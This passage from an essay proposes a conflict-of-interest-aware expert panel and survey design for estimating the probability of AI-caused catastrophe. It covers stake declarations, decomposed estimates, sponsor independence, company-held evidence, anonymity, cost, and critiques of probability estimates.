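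A committee of three, with no ties to the participants or the sponsor, would read the forms and check some of them against public records. This follows the advice of Tucker and colleagues and avoids the IPCC's arrangement, in which the leaders judge each other. If someone's stake is too large for them to serve as an evaluator, the committee could invite them to take part as a proponent instead. It would publish the evaluators' declarations in full and the other participants' declarations in broad categories.

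Before anyone gave an estimate, the organisers would also write down whether they expected each type of stake to raise or lower the estimates. Otherwise they could attribute any result to those stakes afterwards, since a company employee has reasons to give either a high or a low estimate.

### From the first estimate to the report

The evaluators would break the main question into three parts:

probability of catastrophe = chance that AI becomes capable of it × chance that someone or some system then attempts it × chance that defences fail

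Suppose one evaluator answers 60%, 20% and 25%, which multiply to 3%, and another answers 60%, 20% and 5%, which multiply to 0.6%. They disagree only about defences, so the facilitator knows to spend the time on that question. A company employee who presents evidence on her employer's safeguards would also deserve especially close questioning there. Evaluators would also estimate the overall probability directly, because a catastrophe might happen in a way that the three parts do not capture. Each evaluator would therefore make four estimates, far fewer than the 50 in the ransomware study.

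The evaluators would give their first estimates in private, then attend three sessions. In the first, the government tester and outside specialists would present public data. In the second, the company staff would present evidence from unreleased models, and in the third, the proponents would debate each other. The evaluators would revise their estimates in private after each session. They would know about every speaker's ties and could privately discount what a speaker said, which the disclosure experiments suggest is easier than doing so to her face.

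Comparing the evaluators' estimates before and after the company session could help show whether groups disagree because of what they know or because of their stake, which a comparison between groups cannot show alone. For example, company employees in the mass survey might give a median of 2%, while academics without company money give 6%. If the evaluators start near 6% and drop to 3% after seeing the companies' evidence, that evidence has persuaded people with little to gain, and knowledge probably explains much of the gap. If they stay near 6%, the evidence the companies were willing to show does not explain the gap, and a stake becomes a more likely cause. With only twelve evaluators, a small shift would be weak evidence.

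Three outside reviewers would follow the project from the beginning. Each camp would choose one, and those two reviewers would choose an elicitation specialist as the third. All three would publish a letter on both the reasoning and the process, as in earthquake studies, but they would be under no pressure to agree.

The sponsor would approve the topic, date and budget in a published contract and then have no say over the questions, participants or analysis. It would see the results when everyone else did. This is stricter than the 2018 earthquake guidelines, under which sponsors appoint the project manager. One critic from each camp would check the wording of the questions. Several funders with different interests could also pool their money, as Tucker and colleagues recommend for the UN panel. The organisers would still know who was funding the survey and could probably guess which result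 the funders would prefer.

The report would give every evaluator's estimates and reasons, and a median for each group of six. If one group ended at 3% and the other at 12%, readers would see that the result depended heavily on who was in each group, which a single average would hide. The UN panel insisted on agreement, and its co-chair Maria Ressa told the General Assembly that consensus had pulled its report towards the centre and that readers were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

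### What a survey of thousands could adopt

| Step in the panel | Copied from | Version for a mass survey |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of stakes | IPCC and EU rules | A few confidential questions |
| Nominations from opposing camps | 1996 nuclear waste position | A published rule for whom to invite |
| Separate roles | Earthquake studies | None |
| Private estimates before and after discussion | Delphi and IDEA | A second round with a summary of the first |
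| Outside reviewers from the start | Earthquake studies | Review of the questions and analysis plan |
| No sponsor influence on questions | 2018 earthquake guidelines, made stricter | The same rule |
| Individual estimates in the report | Climate interviews | An anonymous data file |
| Results by group | Nuclear cost studies | The same, by type of stake |

The easiest improvement would be to ask about stakes at all. Five questions about employment, shares, funding, job plans and public statements would add perhaps two minutes to the 16 that ESPAI takes. They should come after the estimates, so that respondents' answers aren't affected by thinking about their shares. Some people with large holdings will refuse to say, so the survey team should offer "prefer not to answer" and report results for those who choose it separately. It should not publish results for very small groups, because colleagues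 could guess who was in them.

These questions would not reveal small effects. One ESPAI question about extinction had 1,321 answers. If a tenth of those respondents had owned shares in AI companies, the survey would have had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percentage points between the percentages of shareholders and others who put the risk at 5% or more, but it would often have missed a smaller difference.

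A second round costs more because the organisers have to pay people again, and some respondents will drop out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows that a Delphi study can include hundreds of experts. The organisers of a mass survey could instead interview 30 randomly chosen respondents for an hour each about their reasons. At $200 an hour, this would cost $6,000 in fees and provide at least some of the questioning that a panel does.

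### Almost every informed person has a stake

The twelve evaluators would have interests of their own. AI academics benefit when people consider AI important, and forecasters want to look hard to fool. The people with the least at stake may also understand AI the least. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that suitable experts were scarce and that few people knew both AI development and the areas where it might do harm.

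The design needs evaluators whose stakes are small and differ from one another, who are easier to find than evaluators with no stake. The EU filled 60 seats with people who neither worked for an AI provider nor had a compromising contract with one. The UN received over 2,600 applications for the 40 seats on its panel, according to its FAQ, so a shortage of other candidates is probably not why it appointed company staff. But neither body excluded people who depend on donors worried about AI. Excluding them too would shrink the pool, perhaps severely among academics who study catastrophic risk.

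Excluding those academics could make the estimate less accurate. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists did better than superforecasters on AI questions. The proponents can explain what they know, but an evaluator may not be able to tell which of two confident specialists is right. If the organisers cannot find four knowledgeable AI academics who meet the rules, they should relax the rule on past grants before the one on shares, and disclose that they did.

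### Companies control unpublished evidence

Company staff would have five of the 24 seats, so the panel would keep some of their knowledge. But each company would decide what its employees could present. It could send someone who knew little, or show only the tests its model passed. The NRC's coolant study had a milder version of this problem when the plant's owner supplied important details late.

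The organisers could send each company the same written list of requests and publish which ones it refused. They could also invite staff from competing companies, who might know which tests a rival had left out. The government tester could describe results that no company had selected, if the testing agreements allowed it.

A member of the EU panel who leads a task can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a provider if at least a third of the panel supports the request. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. A privately funded panel lacks this power, so its report should state how much of the evidence companies provided voluntarily.

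### Named employees may stay silent

The 1996 nuclear waste position required experts to put their names to their judgments. An AI company employee who did this could lose her job, and after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, she might fear that even if her employer promised not to fire her. So the two employees who served as proponents would probably hold views their employers could tolerate.

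The design therefore separates employees' evidence from their forecasts. Those who supply data to the panel would give their names but no probability. The mass survey would be anonymous, and an employee could report a 30% chance of catastrophe without explaining what she had seen. The organisers could not link her answer to her name, so nobody could ask for her reasons. A confidential interview with the facilitator could recover some of them, but the evaluators could not check a claim without knowing its source, and her contract might forbid her to make it.

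Evaluators have less to fear, although an academic who hopes for a company job might still lower a high estimate. The report could list the evaluators' names but identify each set of estimates only by a letter and a broad type of stake. With only twelve people, colleagues might still work out who gave which estimates. Attaching names to the estimates would make evaluators more accountable, so organisers might reasonably let them vote on it in advance, provided the same rule applied to everyone.

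### A long study would be out of date

Oweke notes that the IPCC's assessment cycles take six to seven years. Even if an AI panel took only two years, it would spend much of that time discussing models that were no longer in use.

The procedures do not have to take that long. The UN panel's members took office in February 2026 and had a preliminary report ready for release on 1 July. Most of them attended two or three meetings a week. In *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024) describe applying the NRC's guidance to a single workshop of two and a half hours, with four experts from the NRC and two from industry. But they were collecting practical advice about timing operators' actions and did not ask for probabilities. They also lacked the resources for the continuous review that the NRC recommends.

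The panel of 24 could plausibly finish in five months, with two months for nominations and declarations, and three for the sessions and report. If the twelve evaluators worked 50 hours each and the other twelve people worked 15, the total would be 780 hours, or $156,000 at $200 an hour, not counting staff and reviewers. That is more than ESPAI pays its respondents, but a mass survey is not always faster, as the long wait for ESPAI's 2024 results shows.

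Five months is still a long time in AI. A standing panel could respond more quickly, because its members would already have declared their interests and learned the method. The EU panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. The panel of 24 could likewise reconvene for a day to update its estimates after certain events, which it would agree on in advance. It could also replace a third of its evaluators each year so that they did not become too attached to their earlier answers.

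*Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores a much faster alternative, in which language models simulate the experts. Participants in the workshop on AI risk modelling were interested because human experts are scarce and expensive, but some worried that the approach was new and unproven. It would also reintroduce stakeholder interest, because AI companies build the leading models and train them partly on the writing of people with stakes in AI. A panel could reasonably use a language model to look for arguments the panel had missed, but should not use it as an evaluator on a question about the company that made it.

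### The probability may mean little

Some critics would object to both the panel and the survey because they ask for a number. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, makes this objection. The less dismissive *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but argues that policymakers have ways to handle uncertainty without asking for probabilities.

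If nobody has good evidence for choosing between 0.6% and 3%, selecting evaluators without conflicts of interest will not provide it. In that case, the answers to the three smaller questions may be more useful than the percentage obtained by multiplying them. For example, if a government learned that both groups agreed about AI's capabilities but disagreed about defences, it would know what to test next, even if it ignored the final percentage.
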